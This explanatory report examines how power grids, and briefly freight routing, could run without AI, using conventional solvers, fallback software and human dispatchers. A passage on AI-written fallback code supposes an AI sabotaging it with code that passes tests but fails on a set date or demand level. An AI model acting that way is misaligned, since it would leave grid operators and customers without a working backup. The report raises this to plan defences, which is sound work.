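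Suppose a neighbour with a B of −300 is exporting 60 MW more than scheduled because its governors have raised output. Its error is 60 − 10 × (−300) × (−0.02) = 60 − 60 = 0, so its AGC does not cut the extra output. According to FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, one purpose of the B term is to discourage slower controls from withdrawing the support that governors provide. Each area can therefore work out from its own meters whether it has to act.

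A standard automatic generation control (AGC) program bases its correction on the present error and the error accumulated over recent minutes, then divides it among plants in fixed shares. For a 400 MW correction, three plants with shares of 50, 30 and 20% would increase their output by 200, 120 and 80 MW. If each can add 20 MW a minute, the full correction takes ten minutes. An AI might choose better shares, for instance by using batteries first, but the conventional program would still correct the error.

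### Dispatching at least cost

Economic dispatch chooses an output P for each of n plants. In its simplest form, which ignores power lost in the lines, the problem is:

Minimise C₁(P₁) + C₂(P₂) + … + Cₙ(Pₙ), subject to:

- **Balance:** P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = D
- **Plant limits:** Pᵢ,min ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ,max for each plant i
- **Line limits:** −Fₗ ≤ flow on line l ≤ Fₗ for each line l

Here C is a plant's cost, D is total demand and F is the most power a line may carry. The flow on a line is a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving the grid at each point, with weights that depend on how the lines connect. If each plant's cost rises in proportion to its output, this is a linear program, a type of problem that software has solved reliably for decades.

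Suppose a city needs 600 MW. Plant A can produce up to 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 300 MW at $30. Both are far from the city and send it power over the same line. Plant C, in the city, can produce up to 200 MW at $60.

| Line limit | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW | $15,000 |
| 500 MW | 300 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW | $18,000 |
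| 400 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW | 200 MW | $21,000 |

Anyone can check that the second row is the cheapest possible. The hourly cost, 20A + 30B + 60C, equals 60(A + B + C) − 30(A + B) − 10A. The plants must produce 600 MW in total, A and B together can send at most 500 MW, and A can produce at most 300 MW, so the cost is at least 36,000 − 15,000 − 3,000 = $18,000. Linear programming solvers produce the multipliers in this argument (60, 30 and 10) along with the answer, so a separate program can confirm the result without solving the problem again.

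### Deciding which plants to switch on

Economic dispatch takes the running plants as given. Unit commitment adds a variable u for each plant in each hour, equal to 1 when the plant is on and 0 when it is off. The plant limits become u × Pmin ≤ P ≤ u × Pmax, and the total cost includes the cost of starting plants. Other constraints set limits such as how long a plant must stay off before it restarts.

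On-off decisions make the problem much harder because a plant must either be off or run at or above its minimum output. A solver can no longer move smoothly from one answer to a slightly better one. It also can't try every combination, since a hundred plants over 24 hours have 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns.

Mixed-integer solvers handle such yes-or-no choices without trying every combination. Suppose plant C can't run below 150 MW, and the line limit is 500 MW. The solver begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. With C's switch at 0.6, its output can be anywhere from 90 to 120 MW, so the solver gets the earlier answer of $18,000. No real schedule can cost less, because every real schedule was among the options.

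The solver then splits the problem into two branches. If C is off, only 500 MW can reach the city, so that branch fails. If C is on, it must produce at least 150 MW, which leaves 300 MW for A and 150 MW for B, at a cost of $19,500. No branches remain, so this is the best schedule. In larger problems, the solver drops a branch as soon as its lowest possible cost exceeds that of a schedule already found.

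Operators can also stop the solver early and know the most that a better schedule could save. If the best schedule so far costs $10 million and the solver's lower bound on cost is $9.99 million, no schedule could save more than $10,000. A neural network that proposes a schedule doesn't provide such a bound by itself.

### What learned dispatch adds

Researchers have mostly tested AI on a harder form of dispatch, AC optimal power flow, which includes voltages and the full physics of alternating current. Its equations can cause a solver to stop at an answer that isn't the cheapest, or to find no answer at all.

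*Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network, GraphOPF, on a model of the Korean grid with 4,492 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. GraphOPF took 0.26 seconds per case, compared with 0.59 seconds for a conventional solver on a graphics processor and 5.6 seconds for another on an ordinary processor. GraphOPF's dispatch cost 0.03% more than the conventional solution on the Korean grid, and 0.8 to 2.4% more on four public test grids.

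The extra speed matters little for a single dispatch, because even the slowest method used less than 2% of the time available on a grid that dispatches every five minutes. Removing GraphOPF would not raise costs in these tests either, since the conventional solvers found cheaper dispatches.

Reliability is a better argument for the AI. Song and colleagues also tested both methods on 23 roughly hourly snapshots from one day of Korean grid operation, as plants and lines switched in and out. Conventional solving failed to converge on five of them, while GraphOPF still met about 99% of the limits on average. An operator without AI would have to try another starting point, use a simpler method or stay close to the previous dispatch. But failure to converge can also mean no dispatch satisfies every limit, and an answer that meets 99% of them doesn't rule that out.

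The researchers updated GraphOPF's network for each snapshot, which took 48 to 109 seconds, whereas the conventional solver needed no retraining and finished within five seconds when it succeeded.

In the main Korean test, 99.91% of buses met the balance requirement for reactive power, the part of AC power that supports voltage, but about four buses in a typical case did not. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue in *Assured Autonomy* (2026) that breaking such a constraint makes an action infeasible or hard to certify, which is worse than making it slightly less efficient. They recommend surrounding AI operators with conventional optimization, monitoring and fallbacks.

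AI looks better when compared with simplified conventional methods. On a small test grid with 14 buses, *GENCO* (2026) reports a cost gap of 0.10% for a neural solver and 5.75% for a linear approximation, both measured against a full AC solver, which is also conventional software. The linear method kept every line within its limit but left a power imbalance of 1.4 MW, compared with 0.004 MW for the neural solver. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also reports that a learned method was faster and more accurate than a linear one on local networks, but training it successfully required a conventional power-flow solver inside the training loop.

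Another approach uses AI to give the conventional solver a better starting point. In *WARP*, Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026) found that earlier claims of 30 to 46% fewer solver steps rested on a comparison with a poor starting point that the solver doesn't normally use. Predicting only the dispatch and voltages saved no steps compared with the solver's default. Their own network also predicts the solver's internal quantities, including the multipliers that show which limits matter. On a 118-bus grid, it cut the average from 22.6 steps to 5.4. This is about the safest way to add AI to dispatch, because a utility could remove the network and still run the solver, which would take about four times as many steps.

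Speed matters more for security studies, which repeat the calculation for the loss of each line or plant. At 5.6 seconds each, 1,000 full calculations would take the conventional solver 93 minutes on one computer. GraphOPF would need about four minutes if it required no retraining for each outage. The conventional solver could finish in under five minutes on 20 computers, and utilities can first use linear formulas to screen out harmless outages. A utility could therefore make up for much of the lost speed with more computers, but it would have to buy them in advance.

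### Rerouting power around overloads

AI has a clearer advantage in rerouting power. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside substations, which is often cheaper than moving production to other plants. But the number of possible combinations is enormous. Between 2019 and 2023, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) tested software on this problem. Contestants' programs controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps and had to keep it running while demand changed and, in later rounds, an opponent disconnected lines.

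*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) used the competition's simulator to compare methods on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each scenario lasted up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. With no intervention, the grid kept running for 10.5% of that time on average. A strong learned agent that reacted to each situation without planning ahead kept it running for 91.8%, and the best agent, which combined a neural network with a search through possible sequences of actions, reached 98.4%.

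Most of that benefit may come from the search. In a separate comparison, a version that searched without learned guidance survived 7,220 steps, or about 90%, nearly the same as the guided version. The unguided version still trained a network on what the search found, so it isn't a purely conventional controller. But Zetto and colleagues note that programs with no reinforcement learning also placed in the top three several times. One of them, an expert system built from specialists' rules, came second in 2021 (De Mol, Barbieri and colleagues, 2025, *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*).

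Even the learned entries rely on handwritten rules. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) found such rules in every solution they surveyed in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. Common rules are to leave the grid alone until a line nears its limit, reconnect lines as soon as possible and restore the standard layout when conditions are calm. The paper also found that simulating every available action and picking the best one works quite well but takes a lot of computing.

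Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, measured the trade-off between reward and computing time on five unseen week-long scenarios. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions, their agent earned 94.6% as much reward as exhaustive one-step search, in about 1/200 of the time. But the search averaged only 0.18 seconds per five-minute step, so the slower conventional method is the better choice on this grid, although steps with an overload may take much longer.

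The exhaustive search was not run on the hardest grid, which had 118 substations and an opponent cutting lines. The paper's agent survived 435 of 2,017 steps on that grid, and a specialised competitor that combines learning with handwritten rules survived 718. Neither was allowed to adjust power plants, so real operators would have more options. The result still suggests that exhaustive search would be a poor substitute on a national grid with thousands of substations. A utility that lost its rerouting AI would have to use a short list of tested switching actions and pay more to move production between plants. It could keep the power on at a financial loss if it had enough plants in the right places.

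### Losing the forecasts

A perfect optimizer can still make a bad plan from a bad forecast. In the three-plant example, the solver would leave plant C off if the forecast were 480 MW. If demand then reached 600 MW, the line could bring in only 500 MW and the city would be 100 MW short until C started.

Older forecasting methods can fill part of the gap. A utility can combine a weather service's forecast with a statistical formula for demand, or start from a similar past day. Researchers had also investigated neural networks for predicting demand by 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024). A small, old network that a utility can inspect and run on its own machines might be an acceptable substitute for a large one it no longer trusts.

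Forecasts matter most for unit commitment, the advance decision about which plants to run, and operators usually protect against forecast errors by keeping more plants in reserve. Forecasts matter less for faster decisions. Automatic generation control (AGC) works from measurements and needs no forecast, and for dispatch five minutes ahead, operators can reasonably estimate demand from its current level and recent trend.

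On a system with 40 gigawatts of demand, a 2% standard deviation in forecast error is 800 megawatts (MW). A utility that holds reserves for two standard deviations needs 1,600 MW. If removing the AI raised the standard deviation to 4%, the utility would need 3,200 MW. At an illustrative price of $10 per MW per hour, the extra 1,600 MW would cost about $140 million a year.

Keeping the old 1,600 MW reserve would be dangerous. It covers two standard deviations of the old forecast error, so if errors are normally distributed, it falls short in about 2.3% of hours, or 200 hours a year. With the larger error, it would cover only one standard deviation and fall short in about 16% of hours, or 1,390 a year.

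A doubling is probably pessimistic. The best result that Stewart and colleagues cite for learned forecasts is a 30% cut in imbalances. Losing that improvement would raise imbalances by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), and the reserve in this example would grow to about 2,290 MW. Reserves also cover other risks, such as plant failures, which don't grow when forecasts get worse, so the total might rise by a smaller percentage than the share that covers forecast errors. The utility would still need additional plants and fuel to run them.

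### A grid designed around AI

Tests can overstate how well conventional software would replace AI later, because the grid may change in the meantime. AI's better forecasts let a utility hold less reserve, and its better control lets the utility run lines closer to their limits. Both save money, and regulators may reasonably expect utilities to pass the savings on to customers. After some years, the spare plants that conventional software would need might have closed.

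In the three-plant example, suppose an AI reacts to faults so quickly that operators can safely send 500 MW over the line, but with conventional software they can safely send only 400 MW. Removing the AI then raises the cost from $18,000 to $21,000 an hour, and the city still gets all its power because plant C can produce 200 MW. But if C's owner had closed half the plant because the AI never called for more than 100 MW from it, the city would be 100 MW short with conventional software, and a better dispatch program could not make up the shortage.

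This shrinks the substitute's recoverable range, the conditions from which it can keep or restore safe operation. Dogoulis and Cordy write that modern grids already run close to their thermal and security limits because generation and demand vary more and operating margins have tightened.

This could happen with equipment as well as reserves. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI trained to control devices that change how readily a transmission line carries current. After a line fails, the AI adjusts these devices to reduce swings in frequency across the grid. The researchers simulated 105 single-line faults on a simplified model of the British grid with 54 buses and 114 lines. Over the ten seconds after a fault, the AI cut frequency fluctuations by about 53% on average compared with no control.

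Park and colleagues also used the same AI to decide where to put the devices. They ranked the lines by how strongly the AI adjusted them, and found that the top 35 were enough to reach the lowest level of fluctuation. A ranking based on a standard measure of power flow needed about 100. Five devices on the lines the AI adjusted most gave most of the benefit. At the paper's figure of $20 million per device, five would cost $100 million, compared with $2.28 billion for all 114 lines.

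A grid company would find that saving hard to refuse, but its five devices would then be in places chosen to suit one controller. Park and colleagues found no physical property of the lines, such as the power at their ends or their importance as a route, that explained the ranking well, so engineers writing a replacement controller would have little to guide them. The main tests compare the AI with no control and use the AI to operate the devices under every ranking, so they don't show how a conventional controller would do at the same five sites.

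If the company fixed the devices at neutral settings, average fluctuations would roughly double. That might be harmless on a grid with plenty of inertia from spinning generators, but it would be more dangerous if the company had let those generators shut down because the AI was keeping the grid steady.

Simple software may be able to replace the AI, because the AI acts only once after each fault. For a given state of the grid, its decisions for 105 faults and five devices would fit in a table of 525 numbers. Engineers already program fixed responses to particular faults. They would need many such tables to cover different levels of demand and generation, and would have to test each one without relying on the AI's judgement. None of this is ready for practical use yet, because the study doesn't cover simultaneous faults or a full-size grid.

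### Paying for wider margins

Operators could respond to the loss of AI, at higher cost, by starting more plants, lowering the flows on important lines and asking large customers to use less power. This is a good option as long as the necessary plants and lines exist, and operators already do it when they face uncertainty, such as an approaching storm. It works best when they have enough warning to take these steps before they remove the AI.

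Conventional software can replace the AI only if the grid has the necessary equipment. A utility can raise its reserve target in a minute, but it may need years to build a power station. Planners would therefore have to decide in advance that the grid must be able to run without AI, and customers would pay for plants that seemed unnecessary. In the example above, they would pay to keep the other half of plant C open.

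A utility can track this risk, and also find outdated data, by regularly running the conventional software alongside the AI and recording whether the software finds a secure schedule with the plants and lines then available. A growing shortfall would show that the grid was changing in ways the software couldn't handle. The test should also use the older forecasts, because a dispatch program that passes with the AI's forecasts might fail without them.

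### Using AI to write the substitute

AI could also make conventional software cheaper to maintain. It can update old code, fix bugs and rewrite programs for new computers, work that a small utility might otherwise abandon. It is also increasingly capable of formal verification, which establishes by mathematical proof what a program can and cannot do. This used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

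According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs rule out crashes at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment. A dispatch program with the same guarantees could still overload a line. Engineers would have to specify the other properties they wanted proved, for example that every dispatch the program issues meets the balance, plant and line limits.

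A utility can use fallback dispatch software written by an AI without trusting that AI very much, because the software's answers are easy to check. This holds even if the utility is removing a similar AI that it no longer trusts. A short program that people write and understand can add up the plants' outputs, calculate the flow on each line and reject any answer that breaks a limit. It can also check the cost with the multipliers, as in the $18,000 example. Proving that a unit commitment schedule is the cheapest takes more work, but checking that it obeys the limits is still simple.

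A proof also lets engineers trust code without reading all of it, if a separate, trustworthy program checks the proof. They would still have to read the statement the AI proved, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. They would also have to check the data, because if someone entered a line's limit as 800 MW instead of 500 MW, both the dispatch program and its checker would accept an overload.

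None of these checks helps if the fallback gives no answer. An AI could sabotage the fallback by writing a program that answers correctly in every test but gives no answer on a certain date or above a certain level of demand. Engineers could ask for a proof that whenever an answer exists, the program returns one within a set time, though this is harder to prove than that the program never crashes. They could also keep a second program from a different author, even a crude one that costs more to run, and use it regularly enough to know that it works.

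## Running the grid with human dispatchers

If the fallback programs also failed, or nobody trusted them, people would have to run the grid themselves. They could plan which plants to switch on and set the output of a few dozen large plants through the day. They could also correct the frequency, though more slowly than software does. But they could not react in time to a sudden loss of power or give separate instructions to millions of batteries and cars.

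| Control | Can people take over? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and governors | No | Working local devices with sound settings |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) | Partly, over minutes | A frequency meter, telephones and a few flexible plants |
| Economic dispatch | Yes, for large plants about once an hour | More reserves and emptier lines |
| Unit commitment and forecasting | Yes | Experienced planners and several hours |
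| Small batteries and vehicles | Not one by one | Large groups or fixed rules in each device |

### The first five seconds

When a power plant fails, the other spinning machines on the grid make up the missing power from their own stored energy, and they slow down as they do so. The frequency initially falls at this rate:

Rate of fall = nominal frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

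The factor of 2 comes from kinetic energy being proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its kinetic energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy and loses 1,000 MW of generation. The frequency begins to fall by 50 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 0.25 Hz per second. Without an automatic response, it would reach 48.8 Hz, where relays in Great Britain start cutting off customers, in 1.2 ÷ 0.25 = 4.8 seconds. Motors use a little less power as they slow, which would add some time, but a dispatcher would still have barely enough time to read the alarm. On a grid with half as much stored energy, the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in 2.4 seconds after the same loss.

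People therefore depend on governors, fast batteries and relays to get through the first seconds. Once these have stopped the fall in frequency, dispatchers have minutes to bring it back to normal. In the earlier example of a 400 MW correction, AGC took ten minutes. A dispatcher would take 12 minutes by phoning the three plants in turn, at two minutes a call, starting with the plant that had the most to add.

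Plant operators could also help balance the grid without a phone call. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, so each operator can read the overall balance from a frequency meter. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) includes a guide for plants in western North America to operate by frequency when all communications have failed. Each plant must correct only its share of the error, because the grid would overshoot if every operator tried to correct all of it.

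A dispatcher could handle one large correction almost as well as AGC does, but AGC also makes small corrections every few seconds, continuously. Dispatchers would have to ignore the small errors, so the frequency would vary more and the governors would have to compensate more.

### How many dispatchers it takes

The number of dispatchers needed is the number of plants times the minutes per call, divided by the minutes between instructions to each plant. Two minutes is a reasonable guess for a call in which the dispatcher gives a new output and a time, the plant operator repeats them back, and both write them down.

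| Plants | Time between instructions | Dispatchers on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 500 | 1 hour | 17 |
| 60 | 5 minutes | 24 |
| 60 | 1 hour | 2 |

Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, so copying five-minute dispatch by telephone would require around 1,000 trained people. Giving hourly instructions to 60 large plants would require about ten, with two on duty at a time. Those two would be on the phone for the entire hour, however, so a sensible company would at least double their number and have other people watch the lines and plan ahead.

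The other 440 plants could follow a timetable that planners sent the day before. Guttromson and colleagues recommend that grid operators continuously prepare and distribute emergency schedules, so that every plant already has one when communications fail. Conventional dispatch software could produce these schedules, and dispatchers would need to call only the plants whose instructions had changed.

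### What hourly instructions cost

Suppose demand will rise by 3,000 MW over the next hour. If the plants held a constant output between calls, they would be 3,000 MW short by the end of the hour. Dispatchers could avoid this by asking each of the 60 plants to add 50 MW gradually over the hour. Any remaining shortage would come only from forecast errors, but hour-ahead forecasts are less accurate than five-minute-ahead ones, so the grid would need more reserves.

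At the earlier illustrative price of $10 per MW per hour, an extra 500 MW of reserves would cost $120,000 a day. Hourly dispatch would also use some expensive plants when cheaper ones were available. Moving 500 MW to plants that cost $20 more per megawatt-hour would add $240,000 a day. On a grid that supplies 30,000 MW at an average of $50 per megawatt-hour, the two together would raise costs by about 1%, which a utility could afford for months.

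Overloaded lines are a more serious problem, because a line can carry too much power even when total supply matches demand. Guttromson and colleagues examined this on a simplified model of the western North American grid, with demand near its peak, at 106 gigawatts (GW). They randomly varied the plants' outputs by up to 15% while holding the total constant, to represent plants drifting away from a secure schedule. The drift overloaded lines and major transmission routes, which raises the risk that one failure will set off others.

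The study also simulated the loss of an automatic scheme that disconnects power plants in the Pacific Northwest when a fault affects the lines between Oregon and California. Dispatchers could not disconnect the plants quickly enough by phone, so they would have to send less power over those lines in advance. The study concludes that a grid without communications has to deliver less power to stay reliable.

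Both simulations are worst cases for a utility that has removed only an AI controller. If SCADA still worked, dispatchers could see a line heating up and phone the plants responsible. They would still want to keep less power on the lines than the AI did, because they would need several minutes to respond to each overload.

### Millions of small devices

Calling a million home batteries every hour would take 33,000 dispatchers. If companies grouped the batteries into 100 fleets of 10,000, four dispatchers could call every fleet each hour. Each company would still need a way to pass the instruction to its batteries, but the instruction could be as simple as running at 40% of maximum power. This would fail if the only software that can reach the batteries is the AI that the grid operator is trying to remove.

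Devices that follow fixed local rules need no calls. A battery could act like a governor, supplying an extra kilowatt for every 0.1 Hz that the frequency falls below normal. A million of these batteries would supply an extra 1,000 MW when the frequency was 0.1 Hz low, if they had enough charge. Electric cars could charge overnight, each starting at a random time so that they did not all switch on together.

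These rules would waste some of the batteries' value. A battery that reacts only to frequency can't account for an overloaded line nearby or the need to save charge for a cold evening tomorrow. The rules also have to be on the devices before anyone needs them, because a utility that has lost contact with a million batteries can't easily send them new instructions.

### Dispatch before computers

Grids ran for decades without computers. By 1914 the United States had 55 transmission systems operating above 70,000 volts, according to Guttromson and colleagues. Governors with spinning flywheels steadied the machines, and companies coordinated their plants by telephone.

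People also performed an early version of automatic generation control (AGC) manually. In 1916 the inventor Henry Warren installed a clock at a Boston power station with one hand driven by a pendulum and another by the grid's frequency. When the hands drifted apart, operators adjusted the turbines until the hands lined up again. Dispatchers later used cost tables and special slide rules to keep costs down when dividing demand among plants.

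This history is good evidence that people can dispatch power, but they did it on a grid with more room for error. They had fewer plants to call, and many substations had staff on site. From the late 1960s, American utilities came under financial pressure to build fewer lines, and they used communications and computer control to send more power through the lines they had. Guttromson and colleagues write that this made the grid more efficient but left it with smaller stability margins, which people or machines have to manage actively. Utilities that went back to the old methods would also have to restore some of the old margins, by sending less power through their lines or building more of them.

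### When control-room software fails

North American grid companies lose part of their energy management system (EMS) dozens of times a year, and these outages provide a modern record of how operators cope. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 such events. The median outage lasted about an hour in each of the three years. None of the events led to the loss of a power plant, a transmission line or any customer's supply.

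| What failed | Events, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|
| Programs that estimate the grid's condition and test possible failures | 103 |
| SCADA | 77 |
| Devices that send measurements from substations and plants | 25 |
| Data links between control centres | 13 |
| AGC | 2 |

None of the 220 events cut off customers, which is reassuring about short outages. If each event had carried a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of getting through all 220 without a loss would have been about 11% (0.99²²⁰ ≈ 0.11). The average risk was therefore probably not much above 1% per event, and it may have been far lower.

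But the record contains little evidence about AGC, which failed only twice, both times because of bugs in a routine software update. In about two-thirds of the events, the central SCADA system kept working, and operators lost something less essential. The outages were also mostly local, so a company that could not see its own grid could usually ask its neighbours or the regional coordinator what they saw. If an AI supplier served many companies, its failure might leave them all without help at once.

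The figures omit outages of less than half an hour, so the typical failure is shorter than the reported median. The drop in the annual count from 88 to 58 is also misleading. From April 2019, the mandatory reporting rule clearly covered only a complete loss of monitoring or control, and NERC thinks companies stopped reporting many partial losses. Losses of SCADA rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020.

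More recent figures are stronger evidence, because more of the failures were complete. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 42 events in 2024, up from 33 the year before. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. Again, no customers lost power as a result. The average loss of monitoring or control from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes. Some of the causes were mundane, such as an expired licence for the connection between two control centres and a wrong setting on a replacement clock.

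In most of these events, the grid was healthy when the software failed. Plants could continue at their last settings while governors dealt with small changes, so operators mainly had to keep watch and avoid mistakes. A software failure is much more dangerous when equipment is failing too. In August 2003 the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators realising. They missed a series of line failures that grew into a blackout affecting about 50 million people. Dispatchers who take over from an AI at least know to be careful, unless the AI fails without anyone noticing.

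### Days without control-room systems

An hour's outage doesn't show how long operators could keep going. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from a forum of North American transmission companies, considers a complete loss of EMS and SCADA across several regions for several days. The forum calls its answer a "spare tire", a way to keep operating at reduced performance until the proper equipment is back.

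It surveyed a limited number of companies on which of 11 capabilities would matter most. Telephone or radio contact with other organisations came first, and contact with the company's own staff came second. Calculating the area control error and measuring frequency came next. AGC and generation dispatch shared sixth place, the programs that estimate the grid's condition came eighth, and forecasts of demand and wind came last. At least half of the companies had more than one backup for each of the top four. The ranking fits the workload arithmetic, since a dispatcher with a phone and a frequency meter can do a crude version of the job but can't use even an excellent forecast without a way to reach the plants.

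Without SCADA, workers have to read the meters at substations. NATF describes these workers as human versions of the devices that normally send the measurements. EPRI has developed a method to identify the substations that need them most and turn their readings into a usable picture of the grid. Guttromson and colleagues propose that control rooms contact power plants first and staffed substations second.

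To operate 100 substations manually, with two workers at each on 12-hour shifts, a company would need 400 workers. NATF points out that these same people would be needed to repair the system. It concludes that a company can't keep up manual operation indefinitely, and warns that existing procedures may not cover a long emergency in detail.

Companies are better prepared to restart a grid manually than to run one manually for a long time. FERC and NERC (2017) found that every company they studied could carry out its restoration plan without SCADA or an EMS, and Ukrainian crews restored power by hand after a cyberattack in 2015. A company that removed only its AI controller would have a much easier task than in either of those cases, as long as it could still trust its SCADA measurements and send commands.

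### Australia in June 2022

The largest recent case of people taking over decisions from a grid's software lasted nearly two weeks. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid for the country's eastern and southern states. Its dispatch program normally sets each plant's output every five minutes, based on owners' offers. In June 2022, fuel was expensive, many plants were out of service, and winter demand was high. After a week of very high prices, a price cap of A$300 per megawatt-hour took effect, and owners withdrew much of their capacity from the market.

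AEMO responded by directing plants to be available. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) records 483 notices connected with these directions between 10 and 24 June. The directed capacity reached nearly 5 GW on 14 and 15 June. AEMO forecast that without the directions and other emergency measures, shortages would at times have equalled about a third of the grid's peak winter demand. No customers were cut off involuntarily, but AEMO paid for emergency reserves, including cuts in consumption by large users, and governments asked households to save power.

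Staff worked out the directions largely by hand. They phoned power stations to ask how much coal, gas, diesel or water each had, and a scheduling team planned 24 hours ahead. The team had to allow for how long each plant took to start, how quickly it could change its output and how long it had to run once started. Limited fuel made the choices harder, because a coal plant that ran more one day might have to run less the next. AEMO once scheduled extra coal generation for a day of low wind because it expected much stronger wind the day after.

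The staff then entered their decisions into the dispatch program as constraints. At first the program overrode some of these constraints whenever it detected an overloaded route or a shortage of reserves. From about 16 June, staff mostly used a different type of constraint, designed for plants that fail to follow instructions, which sets a plant's target to its last measured output.

These constraints often conflicted. AEMO normally has to resolve such conflicts by hand in one or two five-minute intervals a year. This time it had to do so in about 200 intervals over three days, or 23% of the total. AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022) puts the share at up to half at times. AEMO found that its staff could not keep up. It suspended the market on the afternoon of 15 June and set prices from a schedule based on earlier weeks.

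Market rules required AEMO to calculate a valid price for every interval. Staff couldn't do that by hand 200 times, but they could still decide which plants should run. By suspending market pricing, AEMO let them concentrate on supply. A grid operator that had lost its AI could do the same, though it would have to work out later who owed what to whom.

One of the close calls came on the morning of 13 June, when power flowing into Queensland exceeded the secure limit for about an hour, by as much as 387 MW. If the region's largest generator had failed during that hour, voltages could have collapsed. AEMO had begun ordering more generation at 6:00, about half an hour before the flow passed the limit, but many of the plants did not start increasing output until 6:55. Better software would have helped only a little, because much of the delay came from the plants and no forecast had predicted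 the shortage.

Four days later, demand rose by about 900 MW in 15 minutes as the sun set, faster than forecast, and the frequency dropped to 49.79 Hz. AGC was working but had as little as 58 MW of adjustable output, compared with the usual minimum of 220 MW. Local responses at many plants limited the fall, but other devices had fixed triggers between 49.8 and 49.6 Hz, so most never switched on. The frequency took almost seven minutes to return to its normal range and stay there. A grid that relied on fixed local rules could more often have significant frequency errors that don't trigger these devices.

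AEMO restored market prices on 23 June after testing the calculations alongside the emergency arrangements for 24 hours, and it ended the suspension the next day. Even then, a software error caused it to publish prices of zero for the services that control frequency.

The Australian case is strong evidence that people can plan which plants to run, even when fuel is scarce and owners are withdrawing capacity. It provides little evidence about five-minute dispatch, because AEMO's dispatch program and AGC kept working throughout. On the busiest day, AEMO issued 110 notices, about one every 13 minutes, whereas instructing 500 plants every five minutes would take 144,000 instructions a day. If the dispatch program had failed as well, AEMO would have had to call far fewer plants and accept the drawbacks of hourly control.

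### Keeping the skill

The operators in Australia and North America knew their grids because they ran them every day. Dispatchers who had spent ten years watching an AI run the grid would not have that knowledge. If 10% of a control room's staff left each year, only about 35% of those who had once dispatched by hand would remain after a decade (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and they would be out of practice. Power station staff could lose the skill too, and a station that the AI controlled remotely might have nobody on site to answer the phone. NERC recommends drills and real-life practice for running the grid without an EMS, and NATF urges companies to identify the skills needed for manual operation. An annual drill would probably keep the written procedure up to date, but it would not teach a new dispatcher which plants tend to start late. Dispatchers would learn more by regularly running the real grid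 themselves for a shift, starting on mild days with plenty of spare capacity.

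## Routing, scheduling and dispatching freight and flights without AI

Freight can usually wait, so a poor plan tends to make deliveries late without shutting down the network. Routing and scheduling are still hard because many choices depend on each other. Moving one parcel to another truck changes both trucks' routes, and may push a driver past the legal limit on working hours or make a container miss its train.

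Conventional software can route, schedule and dispatch freight and flights about as well as AI, and often better, if someone has already adapted it to the company's business. People cannot keep up at normal volumes, so a company that had to rely on them would need to reduce its service to a level they could manage.

### The vehicle routing problem

In the vehicle routing problem, a fleet sets out from a depot to serve a set of customers at the lowest total travel cost. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, give the standard version, in which every vehicle has the same capacity. A valid plan obeys four rules:

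- Each customer gets exactly one visit, from one vehicle.
- Every vehicle starts and finishes at the depot.
- The orders on a vehicle never add up to more than its capacity.
- Each route is a single loop through the depot, with no separate loops elsewhere.

Real companies add more rules, such as delivery windows and drivers' breaks.

Suppose one van has to make four deliveries along a straight road. Stop A is 2 km east of the depot, B is 3 km west, C is 8 km east and D is 16 km west. A driver who always goes to the nearest remaining stop visits them in the order A, B, C, D and drives 2 + 5 + 11 + 24 + 16 = 58 km. The order A, C, B, D takes 2 + 6 + 11 + 13 + 16 = 48 km. No route can be shorter, because the van has to go 16 km west and 8 km east and come back each time. The nearest-stop route is 21% longer, and the van would drive the same 58 km if it returned to the depot after every delivery.

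A van can visit four stops in 24 orders, so a person can check them all. Twenty stops have about 2.4 billion billion orders, and with several vans the planner also has to decide which van serves which stop.

### How conventional software finds routes

The savings heuristic, which dates from the 1960s, begins with a separate round trip to each stop and then merges trips. Merging the trips to stops i and j saves:

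Saving = (depot to i) + (depot to j) − (i to j)

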